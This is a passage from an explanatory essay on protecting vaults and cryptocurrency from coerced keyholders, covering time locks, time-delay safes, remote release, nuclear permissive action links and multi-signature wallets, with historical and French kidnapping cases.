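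The inventor James Sargent had already proposed dual control as an answer to coercion. He patented a double lock in December 1868, and the Hagley Museum, which holds the model, quotes his reasons. Burglars "sometimes force the single holder of the combination" to unlock the vault, he wrote, so a bank could give two people different combinations and the vault would open only when both were present. A bank could also set the lock so that either combination opened it, in case one half broke. That setting would have made coercion easier, because robbers could target either holder's household.

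Sargent's double lock forced robbers to seize two people instead of one, which is roughly what the Northern Bank gang did in 2004. A time lock stays shut at night no matter how many keyholders the robbers have.

### Great Barrington, 1875

On a Tuesday in late May 1875, workmen installed a Sargent & Greenleaf time lock at the National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. That Friday night, eight men broke into the house where the bank's cashier, Frederick Deland, lived with his parents, his sister and a servant. Deland described the events in a letter to his uncle, which The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington's 49th Regiment volunteers* quotes at length.

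Deland told them the vault would not open. The leader left with the bank key, came back agitated an hour later, and marched Deland to the bank. Deland unlocked the vault, but the timer held the bolts in place. The leader tried it himself and also failed. On the way back he asked why the bank had bought the lock, and Deland said it was to prevent this kind of robbery. The leader laughed and called it "a pretty good thing".

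The robbers then tied up the family, took some bonds from a desk and fled. They tied up even Deland's father, who was very ill and died within a month. Deland wrote that the bank had come out of it "very nicely" and that his family were "the only sufferers".

The lock saved the bank's money, but it could have spared the family only if the robbers had known about it and stayed away. The Berkshire Edge says they failed because they hadn't read the newspaper, and mentions a report of the installation dated 17 February. That date doesn't fit Deland's letter, which puts the installation three days before the robbery. If the letter is right, the gang had already spent weeks planning the robbery when the lock was installed.

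### Northampton, 1876

Eight months later, robbers used much the same method on the Northampton National Bank, also in Massachusetts, and it worked. According to Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*, the bank had fitted a lock in 1874 that needed both a key and a combination. William Edson, the safe company's employee who installed it, was secretly working with the robbers. On a later visit he copied the key and encouraged the bank to give up split knowledge of the combination. The cashier, John Whittelsey, had known half of it and a clerk the rest, but Edson and the manager agreed that only Whittelsey should know it.

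The gang broke into Whittelsey's home shortly after midnight on 26 January 1876 and handcuffed the seven people there. Whittelsey refused to give the combination, then gave a false one, and gave the real one only after hours of violence. According to Mass Moments, he believed the combination was useless without the key. The robbers left for the bank just before 4 a.m. and took $1.6 million in cash and securities. Nobody raised the alarm until 6.30.

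Other accounts disagree about what happened. The New England Historical Society says the gang marched Whittelsey to the bank, while Mass Moments says they forced the combination out of him at his house. Bank Note History's *Northampton NB/Northampton NB & TC, Northampton, MA (Charter 1018)* says the vault had a "chronometer lock", Whittelsey held one of four parts of its key, and the gang got away with only his watch and the money in his house. This version probably dates from the first day, when the damaged lock kept the bank's officers out of the vault and they couldn't see that it was empty.

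Deland had also called his time lock a "chronometer", so Northampton may have had a time lock. If so, it can't have been set and working, because it would have kept the vault shut at 4 a.m. whatever Whittelsey told the robbers.

The two robberies may have involved some of the same people. The Berkshire Edge names "Red" Leary as the purported leader at Great Barrington, and Bank Note History credits the Northampton robbery to Leary and his gang. The comparison isn't perfect, since Edson's help gave the robbers an advantage at Northampton. But at Great Barrington the robbers couldn't get into the vault even though the keyholder was there and did as they told him.

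### How time locks spread

Time locks existed well before bankers wanted them. A bank in Milford, Massachusetts, had one of Amos Holbrook's time locks in 1858, but he made fewer than a dozen. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* says bankers disliked a lock that would keep them out of their own vaults, but changed their minds after robbers kidnapped several bank managers in the late 1860s.

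Sargent & Greenleaf's Model 2, introduced in 1874, was the first time lock to sell well. It cost about $400, and a time lock could cost as much as the safe it was fitted to. The firm still sold thousands, and by 1877 time locks were the standard for vault security, according to *Short-lived time lock companies*, another page by the same collector.

Lock makers dealt with the fear of lockouts by fitting two or more clockwork timers, any one of which could release the door. They also sold annual servicing and insurance. *A brief history of the time lock industry* claims that no properly maintained mechanical lock with at least two timers has ever locked out its owner. The claim comes from an enthusiast and would be hard to verify, but banks are unlikely to have kept buying the locks if lockouts had been common.

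Robbers went on coercing people wherever it still worked. On a Sunday morning in October 1878, masked men forced the janitor of the Manhattan Savings Institution in New York to give up the vault's keys and combination, and stole nearly $3 million in securities and money, according to a New-York Tribune report reproduced in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*. A time lock set until Monday would have kept them out, so the vault presumably didn't have one, or nobody had set it.

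### How the two kinds of lock work

A time lock is mounted on the inside of the vault door, where nobody can reach it while the door is shut. At closing time, staff set its timers to run until the vault should next open. Until then, the lock blocks the bolts or, in some designs, the combination lock. When the first timer runs out, the bolts are free to move, but someone must still enter the combination to open the door. The patent in dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Yale Lock Mfg. Co. v. Berkshire Nat'l Bank* (1890) covered this pairing of a time lock inside the door with a combination or key lock worked from outside.

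The timer also strengthens split knowledge, because a cashier who has learned the manager's half of the combination still can't use it at night. However, a time lock gives no protection if the last person out fails to set it, through carelessness or under threat. A bank can reduce that risk by having a second person check the setting at closing.

A time-delay lock is for working hours, and entering the right code only starts its countdown. Some locks worked as both a time-delay lock and a time lock. One that the lockmaker Yale sold in about 1928 had two 72-hour timers for nights and weekends, and a third that could hold the vault shut for as little as 15 minutes during the day.

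Time locks and time delays are little use against coercion if somebody on site can cancel the wait, because the gang could threaten that person. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* says nobody can override the delay on the American pharmacy chain's safes.

### Waiting for the bank to open

A time lock prevents the keyholder from opening the vault at night. It doesn't stop a gang from holding a family until morning, as the Killester gang did, or from using the keyholders during their normal shift, as happened at the Northern Bank. Time locks may be part of the reason modern gangs so often hold families overnight, though this is a guess. A gang that could open the vault at 2 a.m. would have little reason to wait for the staff to arrive.

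Waiting is still a burden for the gang. It has to guard the hostages for longer, which gives relatives and neighbours more time to notice. The coerced employee also has to take the money in front of colleagues, one of whom may ring the police, as the bank did in Kimmage. The robbers at Great Barrington left Deland's house instead of waiting for the lock to release, which would have meant robbing a bank on Main Street in daylight.

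Time locks are less useful at sites that handle cash around the clock, because the vault can't stay shut all night. At the Securitas depot, for instance, staff were inside when the gang arrived overnight. These sites have to rely more on time-delay locks, which have a different drawback.

### Fifteen minutes, with and without an alarm

People who design protection for nuclear sites and other high-value targets work on the principle that "delay without detection is not effective". The wording is from Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on the subject and was interviewed by Purvis (2013) in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, teaches that detection and response together must take less time than the intruder needs to finish. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the National Nuclear Security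 Administration, shortens this to "delay after detection".

For a time-delay lock, let D be the length of the delay, a the time between the start of the countdown and the alarm, and r the time police take to respond, including any check that the alarm is real. Police arrive before the door opens only if:

a + r < D

Suppose the delay is 15 minutes and police take 8 minutes to respond. If a coerced employee sends a silent alarm while entering the code, police arrive 7 minutes before the lock opens. If the employee sends no alarm and nobody outside learns of the robbery for six hours, police arrive almost six hours after the lock opens.

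| Alarm raised after countdown starts | Delay left at that moment | Police arrive |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15 minutes | 7 minutes before the door opens |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes before |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes after |
| 6 hours | None | 5 hours 53 minutes after |

The delay would have to be longer than 6 hours and 8 minutes to help in the six-hour case. At the Northern Bank, the first alarm came nearly three hours after the van's final departure, so a 15-minute delay would have achieved very little.

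A delay therefore can't make up for a missing alarm. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a coerced keyholder complied without raising an alarm nine times in ten. If the keyholder is the only source of an alarm, a delay can help in at most one robbery in ten, whether it lasts 15 minutes or an hour. The lock could send a signal when somebody starts the countdown, but during working hours that signal would look the same as one from a routine opening.

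Even when the alarm comes in time, reaching the vault may not end a tiger kidnapping, because the hostages are usually somewhere else. The rule doesn't account for this. A short delay gives officers time to get into position and follow the cash discreetly, but probably not enough time to find the hostages.

### Do time-delay safes reduce robbery?

The most striking figures on time-delay safes come from American pharmacies, where robbers want opioids and other controlled drugs. CVS began fitting the safes in Indianapolis in 2015. Newsday's *CVS installs time-delay pharmacy safes at 140 Long Island stores* reports that, by the company's own figures, robberies fell 70 per cent at its Indianapolis pharmacies and 50 per cent across all its locations with the safes. By the time of the article, CVS had installed them in more than 9,000 pharmacies.

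These are large falls, but the Indianapolis figure probably overstates the safes' effect. CVS started there because the city had many pharmacy robberies, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. Suppose a city normally has 100 robberies a year and a company fits safes after a year with 160. A 70 per cent fall would leave 48, which is only 52 per cent below a normal year. Some robbers may also have moved to other pharmacies, which would help CVS without reducing crime.

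Walgreens, a rival chain, also says its safes have reduced thefts, according to CBS News' *Walgreens Installs Safes To Prevent Prescription Pill Robberies*. Both companies have an interest in telling robbers that the safes work, even if they don't.

Police in Canada, who have less stake in the outcome, report a similar result. In CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto*, police credit the drop to a rule that made the safes compulsory, and a deputy chief in neighbouring Peel Region says robberies fell there too. This evidence is useful, but it is still a before-and-after comparison. A better test would compare pharmacies that got the safes early with similar ones that got them later. The chains installed their safes in stages, so they should have the data.

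The safes probably deter some robbers, because robbers normally want to get in and out "very, very quickly", as a CVS executive told CBS News. Walgreens' surveillance video showed thieves escaping within two minutes. If a safe takes ten minutes to open, such a robber has to stay about six times as long, and customers or police could arrive in that time. Both chains put up signs so that robbers know about the delay before they start.

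Purvis writes that Garcia's design method gives little weight to deterrence because a site has to be able to stop the people it fails to deter. That is sensible for a nuclear site facing a determined attacker, but deterrence matters more for a pharmacy because a robber can easily pick another target or another crime.

A gang planning a tiger kidnapping is closer to Garcia's attacker. It may already have spent weeks preparing, and it expects to hold hostages for hours. The Northern Bank gang held the Wards for about 24 hours, and a 15-minute delay would have added about 1 per cent to that. The gang can also stay away from the vault during the countdown, because the only person waiting beside it is an employee who is supposed to be there. The pharmacy figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the same safes would stop a tiger kidnapping.

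A much longer delay, of a day or more, might defeat a hostage-taker. Delays that long are practical for some things, such as large cryptocurrency withdrawals or changes to important software, but a bank branch needs cash every morning. The branch could still keep most of its cash behind a long delay and a small amount within easy reach, which would limit what a coerced employee could hand over.

### Does a delay put hostages in more danger?

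In a quick robbery, a delay can prolong the danger to staff. KFSN's *Walgreens installs time-delay safes to deter thieves* (2018) explains that robbers would have to stay in the store long enough for police to respond. The pharmacist would also have to stay, and may still be with them when armed officers arrive. The safes make staff safer overall only if they prevent enough robberies to outweigh this added risk.

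In a tiger kidnapping, a short delay probably makes little difference either way. A fifteen-minute delay is less than 2 per cent of the 14 hours that the Killester hostages spent captive. The main risk is that the gang mistakes the wait for a trick, which is less likely if it already knows about the delay.

An overnight time lock could matter much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gangs hold families for three hours when they can open the vault at night and for ten hours when they must wait until morning. If the danger grows in proportion to the time, the lock has to prevent more than 70 per cent of attempts before hostages as a group are any safer. The true figure may be lower, because the first few minutes of a kidnapping are probably more dangerous than an average later hour. A time lock also removes one motive for violence, since a combination beaten out of a cashier at 2 a.m.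 won't open the vault until 9.

That benefit depends on what the robbers know before they arrive. In 1876, robbers at a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, ordered the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, to open the safe. He told them its time lock made this impossible. According to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, published by the OCC, the US bank regulator, the safe was in fact unlocked, but the robbers believed him and never tried it. They murdered Heywood and left with $26.70, while $15,000 stayed in the vault.

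Heywood's claim and the lock at Great Barrington both saved the banks' money, but in both cases the robbers had already reached the keyholder. If a bank wants its time lock to protect staff as well as cash, it therefore has good reason to advertise the lock on the door and in the local press, and to make clear that no employee can open the vault early.

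## Does it help if only someone off site can release the lock?

A time lock keeps every employee out of the vault until morning, but once the bank opens, a gang can force the staff to open it. Remote release covers working hours by requiring someone in another building to agree before the vault opens, so robbers who control everyone on site still can't get in. Like a time lock, it protects the staff as well as the cash only if the robbers know about it before they take a hostage.

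### A one-time code, step by step

Cash machines offer a well-documented example. dormakaba's *Cencon ATM*, a lockmaker's product page, describes a lock that opens with an electronic key and a code that works only once. A repair visit goes roughly like this:

1. The technician arrives with the key and rings a dispatch centre to ask for a code.
2. The dispatcher checks who is calling and whether a visit is due, then reads out the code.
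3. The technician opens the lock with the key and the code, which will never open it again.
4. When the technician locks up, the lock displays a closing code, which goes back to the centre as confirmation.

The technician doesn't know the code until the dispatcher reads it out on a call, so nobody can force it out of him at home the night before, and a stolen key won't open the lock without that call.

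A one-time code does not always involve a second person, though. Sargent and Greenleaf advertises a rival lock whose mobile app produces codes "in seconds without a dispatch call", so if the coerced employee has the app, the gang needs nobody else. According to dormakaba, the Cencon lock also has a separate mode in which bank branch employees use a repeatable code. Branch staff are a common target of tiger kidnappers, and in this mode they can open the lock without calling anyone.

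### What the operator cannot see

Even a careful dispatcher may release the lock to a coerced employee, because the caller is who he says he is, has the right key and is standing at the right machine. Passwords, voice checks and video would all confirm his identity.

Listening for signs of fear would be a poor way for dispatchers to detect coercion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centre handles 100,000 requests a year, one of them from a coerced employee. If dispatchers refused half of coerced callers and 1 per cent of honest ones for sounding nervous, they would turn away about 2,000 honest callers for each robbery they stopped, and would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

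The release therefore has to depend on something the gang can't make the employee supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1214/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which governs vans carrying euro cash across borders, has a good example, although it concerns guns. Armed guards entering a country that doesn't let them carry weapons must lock the weapons in a strongbox on board. Only the van's control centre can release the box, and it must first verify the van's exact location rather than take the crew's word for it.

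Checking location works well here because the rule is about location. In a tiger kidnapping, the centre would need to know whether someone is holding the employee's family, which no instrument detects. It has to rely instead on a fixed schedule, an independent reason for opening the vault, or a direct check on the family.

The same regulation describes banknote containers that the crew can't open outside preset times or places, with settings the crew can't change once the journey has begun. Any unauthorised attempt to open a container permanently marks or damages the notes. A gang could still wait at a permitted stop, so the strictest version gives the crew no access to the notes between a secured area and the inside of the cash machine. Using these containers cuts the required crew of a fully armoured van from three to two, which leaves one fewer household for a gang to threaten.

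An independent reason for access means that someone other than the keyholder has asked for the money. At the Northern Bank, the van collected its loads after closing time, through steel doors that the two coerced employees opened with codes. If a centre in another city had controlled those doors and opened them only for vehicles that another department had booked the day before, the employees could still have carried cash out on foot, as one did with a sports bag holding a little over £1 million. But removing £26.5 million that way would have taken about 25 trips past the guards.

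Checking on the family is the most direct test, but it is also the hardest to do well. A telephone call proves little, because a hostage can be told what to say. A visit by a security guard would be more convincing, but few employees would want one every morning, and the bank would have to keep records of where everyone's children were, which would be very useful to a gang. The check seems more practical for rare events, such as an unscheduled release of a very large sum.

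A bank also has to decide how the dispatcher should respond when a request fails one of these tests. If the dispatcher simply refuses, the employee has to explain the refusal to the gang. The dispatcher could instead give a routine reason for the wait and quietly ring the police, which would raise the alarm even if the employee had been too frightened to use a duress code.

### Withholding the code from the soldiers

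The best-known remote release is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Soldiers can guard and transport the weapon, but they can't arm it until they receive the code. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the United States to buying these locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them.

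An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each harder than the one before:

- stopping a single psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
- making the weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them by force.

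The fourth aim is closest to the problem of a captive keyholder. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) refer to coercion more explicitly, listing "Rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among the threats that the locks address. Threatening the soldiers won't produce the code if they don't have it.

The attackers would still have the weapon and could try to get around the lock. Wiesner therefore thought the equipment of 1962 could not fully achieve the fourth aim. He recommended research into weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to bypass the link. Some later locks took a six-digit code and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If such a lock allowed, say, ten guesses, attackers would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. The containers that spoil their banknotes use the same idea.

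Nuclear control has another advantage over a cash centre because the release normally starts at the top. Soldiers wait for an order, so a request for the code from a lone guard post would look very strange. A cash machine technician asks for codes all day, so one more request attracts no attention. A bank could partly copy the nuclear arrangement by letting the centre decide which vaults to open and when, and giving branch staff no way to request an extra opening. The bank would lose some flexibility, but a gang couldn't force anyone to make a request.

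### Attacking the centre instead

Remote release moves at least one keyholder to an off-site centre, but that person also has a family who can be threatened. The centre may be a more attractive target than any single branch because it can release many locks.

A dispatcher who gives out a code still needs somebody at the vault with a key, so the gang has to coerce people in two places, or coerce one and deceive the other. The bank can make this harder by sending each request to a randomly chosen dispatcher. With 20 on duty, a gang that has coerced one of them has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that person on the first call. If it can make ten calls, the chance rises to about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the system should refuse further requests for a lock after one or two unexplained ones. The bank could also require two dispatchers for large releases.

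A gang gains less from impersonating the centre when the lock itself checks the code, because an impostor can't invent one that works. Impersonation is more dangerous where a guard opens a door on telephoned instructions. An impostor might also persuade staff to leave a safe open for a supposed test. Staff can protect themselves by ringing the centre back on a number they already have. The American nuclear system separates the code that unlocks a weapon from the authenticated order to use it, so a crew with a working code still needs proof that the order is genuine.

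Remote monitoring is a similar-sounding but weaker measure. Professional Security reports that a consultancy recommended third-party remote monitoring against tiger kidnappings. An observer may notice something odd and call the police, but cannot keep the vault shut if the staff can open it themselves.

### When nobody answers

Any lock that depends on a distant centre will sometimes fail to open when it should. A bank that opens its vault 300 times a year and can reach the centre 99.9 per cent of the time should expect about one failed opening every three years. That is inconvenient, but not a strong reason to reject the system. The lock should stay shut when communications fail, because otherwise robbers would have a reason to cut the line.

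Relying on someone off site is riskier for nuclear weapons, because an enemy attack might destroy the communications needed to unlock them. The US Navy long did without permissive action links at sea, partly because submarines are hard to reach. For weapons on land, Wiesner's memo suggested that headquarters could give the number to the American custodian in the field in an emergency. He acknowledged that this would return the weapon to the level of control that existed before the locks. At American missile silos, the unlock code was reportedly eight zeros for years. If so, the military gave up most of the lock's protection, apparently because it worried more about being unable to launch than about an unauthorised launch.

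Banks can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by keeping an emergency code in the manager's desk. This makes the manager a keyholder again, and a gang with an informant may know about the code. Someone trapped in a vault needs a quick way out, but a handle on the inside provides that without letting anyone in. If the lock breaks, the bank can usually borrow cash from another branch while it waits for an engineer.

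### Will the robbers believe it?

A keyholder who can't open the vault can't end the ordeal by obeying. If the robbers think he is lying, they may hurt him or the hostages to change his mind. The OCC says the Northfield robbers of 1876 believed Joseph Lee Heywood when he said the safe was on a time lock, but in the better-known accounts they called him a liar, and beat and threatened him before one of them shot him dead. Employees and hostages are much safer if robbers learn about the lock early, and from something other than a frightened employee.

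*Commercial Robbery*, a British police guide from the National Business Crime Centre, suggests that shops make their cash collection company the sole keyholder of the safe. Staff can drop money in but can't take it out, and notices tell robbers so. The guide also recommends building safes into outside walls, so that collectors can empty them without entering the shop. This arrangement is sensible for the shop, but it moves some of the risk to the collectors, and cash-van workers have also been victims of tiger kidnappings. The guide gives no figures on how well the notices work.

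The most relevant experience comes from American buses. Robberies and assaults of drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*, which analysed exact fares, alarms and photography as remedies. *Crime on the Bus* describes the system that Washington's bus company adopted after the murder of a driver there in 1968. If a passenger paid a 27-cent fare with a dollar, the driver sealed the dollar in an envelope and put it in a locked box that he couldn't open. The passenger got a punched slip to exchange for the change at a company office.

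Once fares went into locked boxes, bus drivers could not hand the money over to a robber. Anyone who paid with a dollar found this out, because the driver couldn't give change. *Reduction of Robberies and Assaults of Bus Drivers, V 3* (1970) found exact fares to be one beneficial solution, and by 1974 exact fares and locked boxes had largely ended the robberies. However, drivers had also stopped carrying change, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from having less to steal. A man who robs a bus for a few dollars is also much easier to deter than a gang that has spent weeks planning a kidnapping.

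The Association of British Bookmakers' *Voluntary Code of Safety and Security National Standards for Bookmakers* (2014) says that robberies of betting shops in London also fell, by 60 per cent in the two years after the industry adopted common security standards. These included security notices, cameras, limits on the cash in tills and, in some shops, time-delay safes. The association calls keeping cash to a minimum the most important factor in reducing robbery, so the notices may have contributed little.

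Falls of this size could leave staff better off overall even if some robbers disbelieved the notice and did more harm. If a notice prevented 60 per cent of robberies, the average harm in each remaining one could rise to 2.5 times its former level (1 ÷ 0.4) before staff as a whole were worse off. If it prevented only 10 per cent, an increase of just over a tenth would cancel the benefit. Nobody has published equivalent figures for tiger kidnappings, and no well-documented case appears to have tested remote release.

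*Tiger Kidnappings*, a paper from the insurer AXA XL, expresses doubt that better physical security will generally thwart the crime. It quotes a crisis consultant who says prevention should concentrate on employees with direct access. That makes sense while such employees exist. Remote release is a bigger change than fitting a stronger door because it aims to leave nobody on site with direct access.

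The claim on the notice also has to be true. An employee described the depot's procedures to the Securitas gang, and a gang with a source like that would hear about any emergency code kept in the manager's desk. It would then have good reason to disbelieve a manager who said that only head office could open the vault.

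## What do attacks on cryptocurrency holders show about shared keys?

A second keyholder is easier to keep off site when the asset is digital, because that person can approve a transfer from anywhere. Some cryptocurrency owners already protect their money this way, using wallets that require approval from k of n keyholders. In recent years criminals have taken many cryptocurrency owners, or their families, captive to force a transfer. Reports of these cases rarely mention how the victim had arranged the keys, so it is hard to tell from them how well shared keys work under coercion.

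A bitcoin is recorded at an address on a public ledger, the blockchain, and anyone with the matching private key (a long secret number) can sign a transfer of it. Möser, Eyal and Sirer (2016) wrote in *Bitcoin Covenants* that anyone with the key can move the funds "instantly, anonymously, and irrevocably". A thief can take cryptocurrency in a few minutes on a telephone, whereas the Northern Bank gang needed a van and two trips. The bank was also able to replace its banknotes afterwards, but nobody can reissue stolen coins. As *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) points out, a coerced transfer is technically valid, so the network does not reject it.

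### Wrench attacks

People in the industry call the physical coercion of a holder a "wrench attack", after an XKCD webcomic in which two characters discuss using a $5 wrench on somebody to get information, instead of a cyberattack. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as physically targeting cryptocurrency owners to take their holdings by force or by threat of force or harm.

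Most wrench attacks are not tiger kidnappings, because the victim hands over their own money. Ordekian and colleagues left out insider threats that didn't target an individual's cryptocurrency, but included three break-ins at cryptocurrency firms in which the attackers assaulted employees. An employee probably has less reason to hold out than an owner, because someone else bears the loss. Both crimes otherwise defeat a lock in the same way, by frightening someone with a valid key into using it.

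### What the study found

Ordekian and colleagues took their figures mainly from 146 news articles, which described 105 attacks that fitted the definition, from December 2014 to October 2023. Of these, 38 were burglaries, 24 were kidnappings and 23 were robberies. They also interviewed ten people, six of whom were victims or knew one, and heard about 11 attacks. They found no reports in about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, and three reports by victims in 45 million posts on the forum Bitcointalk.

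The attackers succeeded in 70 cases, about 71 per cent of those with a known outcome. They failed in 29, according to the study's table (its text gives 28), and the outcome of the other six was unclear. The success rate isn't comparable with the invented 0.9 chance of quiet compliance in the earlier worked example, because some attacks failed for reasons such as an empty wallet. The table doesn't separate victims with shared keys from the rest, so it can't show whether sharing helped.

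Experience with security did not protect people. The interviewees had reported only two of their 11 attacks to the police. Some attacks went unreported because the victims feared that identifying themselves as holders would attract more attackers. If other victims also report so few attacks, the news articles cover a small and probably unusual share of them.

Nearly all the articles (144 of 146) came from a public list kept by Jameson Lopp, so the study and the list are not independent evidence. *France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners* (Comben, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 365 cases in 60 countries by 2026. The list omits attacks that victims didn't report, that police didn't connect with cryptocurrency or that the media didn't cover, according to TidBITS's *Yet another reason to avoid cryptocurrency physical attacks* (2024). Lopp also co-founded Casa, a company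 that works on shared-key wallets, according to Unchained's *Physical Attacks Are on the Rise*. This gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but it is no reason to doubt the individual cases, which anyone can check.

### The French counts

France has the most cases on Lopp's list, and its authorities now count the attacks themselves. Their figures are hard to reconcile.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Cases |
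|---|---|---|---|
| Police intelligence | July 2023 to December 2025 | Kidnappings and attempts | About 40 |
| Organised-crime prosecutors | 2024 | Kidnapping and unlawful detention | 18 |
| Organised-crime prosecutors | 2025 | Kidnapping and unlawful detention | 67 |
| Interior Ministry | 1 January to mid-April 2026 | Kidnappings | 41 |
| Interior Ministry | 1 January to mid-August 2026 | Kidnapping, extortion, threats and violent theft | 90 |

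The police figure comes from a confidential memo described in CoinGeek's *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks*, and Gendarmerie Région Grand Est's *Enlèvements et rançons en cryptomonnaie* (2026) repeats it. The police figure and the prosecutors' series, reported by Coinlive (2026), can't be measuring the same thing, because the prosecutors found more cases in 2025 alone than the police did in two and a half years.

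The prosecutors' case counts are the best evidence that the crime is increasing. Clubic's *Crypto : un homme interpellé pour un home jacking* (2026) reports that prosecutors had counted more than 70 cases in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the year would end with about 105 cases, more than 50% above the 2025 total.

The ministry's figures suggest a high but steady rate within 2026. Its April total, reported in FinanceFeeds' *France Unveils Emergency Security Measures to Combat Surge in Crypto Kidnappings* (2026), works out at one case every 2.6 days, and its August total, reported by Comben, works out at one every 2.5 days. The August total covers more types of offence, so kidnappings alone may have slowed. The ministry told Comben that it had no comparable figures for 2025.

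CertiK, a blockchain security firm, verified 19 attacks in France in 2025, according to CoinGeek, while prosecutors counted 67. If both counts are roughly right, lists built from public reports miss most of the French cases.

### Three attacks in France

In the early hours of 21 January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and his wife from their home in Méreau, central France. They separated the couple and demanded a ransom from another Ledger co-founder, which CoinGeek puts at €10 million in cryptocurrency. Unchained's interviewer said the kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent it to his associates.

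Police freed Balland in Châteauroux on Wednesday night. The GIGN, the gendarmerie's hostage-rescue unit, freed his wife the next day after finding her tied up in a vehicle, according to NPR's *Kidnappers in France target cryptocurrency entrepreneurs for ransom* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports ten arrests. The Paris prosecutor said that part of the ransom had been paid and that investigators had traced and frozen almost all of that money, according to Bloomberg Law's *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping* (2025).

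The recovery shows that calling these transfers "irrevocable" is a little too strong. No one can cancel a confirmed transfer, but the ledger is public, so investigators can follow the coins, and a company that holds or issues them can often freeze them. This depends on someone telling the police quickly, as in Kimmage.

Press accounts don't appear to report whether the payment needed more than one signature. Such a requirement might have made little difference, because the kidnappers had approached someone who was free and had strong reasons to pay. A third signatory who knew about the finger would probably have signed as well. Shared keys can stop a gang from taking the money in secret, but the keyholders can still agree to pay.

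A case from early 2026 looks more like a tiger kidnapping. Kidnappers held a French magistrate and her 67-year-old mother for about 30 hours, and the two women were found injured in a garage in south-east France. The magistrate's partner had a senior job at a cryptocurrency start-up. Asianet Newsable's *France Emerges As Global Epicenter For Crypto Kidnappings* (2026) reports that police arrested six people, one of them a minor, but doesn't say whether anyone paid. It is also unclear whether the kidnappers wanted the partner's own money or the company's. If the company required several signatures, the partner alone could not have paid from its funds, and the kidnappers evidently either didn't know about the rule or didn't expect it to stop them.

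In the third attack, which was much simpler, three men entered the home of a couple in their fifties in Le Chesnay, near Paris, in March 2026. They threatened the woman with a knife until the man sent them about €900,000 in bitcoin, then tied the couple up and left. Clubic reports that police later arrested a suspect in Blois, and that a judge placed him under investigation and in custody. The article doesn't mention the man's wallet, but he was apparently able to send the whole sum himself from home, so a second signature held elsewhere would have mattered most in a robbery like this one.

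### How the authorities responded

The Balland rescue involved more than 230 gendarmes, according to COIN360. After meeting people from the industry in May 2025, the Interior Ministry promised priority access to the emergency services, security audits of exposed people's homes and briefings by elite police units. In April 2026 it announced a national prevention platform, and thousands of people had already registered.

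Police also made 223 arrests between January and July 2026, by the ministry's count. Arrests may not reach the organisers, who are often abroad according to the police memo. Prison doesn't always stop organisers either. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 gendarmes detained four people suspected of ordering attacks, three of them allegedly from their prison cells.

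Priority emergency access helps only if someone can call in time. Near Le Mans in January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes to get an access code (Loupia (2026), in *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*). A family tied up from the start can't call anyone, and 40 minutes is enough to empty a wallet that needs only one signature.

Leaked data may be a bigger problem than response times. Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2026), a French government body, links data leaks to kidnappings of holders and their relatives. Comben describes a breach at a tax-reporting company that affected about 50,000 users, and a tax official near Paris who leaked details of taxpayers' holdings. Such records can identify targets, as the Northern Bank rota did, but on a larger scale, and holders who have to file tax returns can't keep their names out of them.

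### Signatures in different places

A multi-signature wallet applies k-of-n approval to cryptocurrency. In a 2-of-3 wallet, any two of the three private keys can authorize a transfer. Each signer can approve it separately, so nobody has to bring the keys to one place. This is an advantage over splitting a single key into parts, because whoever reassembles the parts holds the whole key.

The number of signatures a wallet requires is a poor guide to how well it protects the holder from coercion, because all the keys may be in the same desk. Suppose a wallet requires two of three keys, and the holder keeps one at home, one in a bank's safe-deposit box, and one with a company that waits a day before signing. A gang that arrives at 2 a.m. can get only the key at home. The bank's opening hours work like a time lock, because the gang would have to wait until morning and send the holder to fetch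 the second key.

If a relative has the second key, a coerced holder can phone and ask for a signature. The relative may be fooled, or may realize what is happening and sign to save the holder. A company with a fixed rule is harder to persuade, and in effect provides remote release. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap* recommends separating keys across people and locations and having a policy on coercion. The policy matters as much as the separation, because a signer without instructions must improvise while someone's life is at risk.

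Requiring signatures from several people can also put more people in danger. Comben cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that relatives and acquaintances were the victims in more than 40 per cent of violent cases in France, compared with 25 to 30 per cent worldwide. Holding a key makes a relative a more useful target, provided the gang knows about it.

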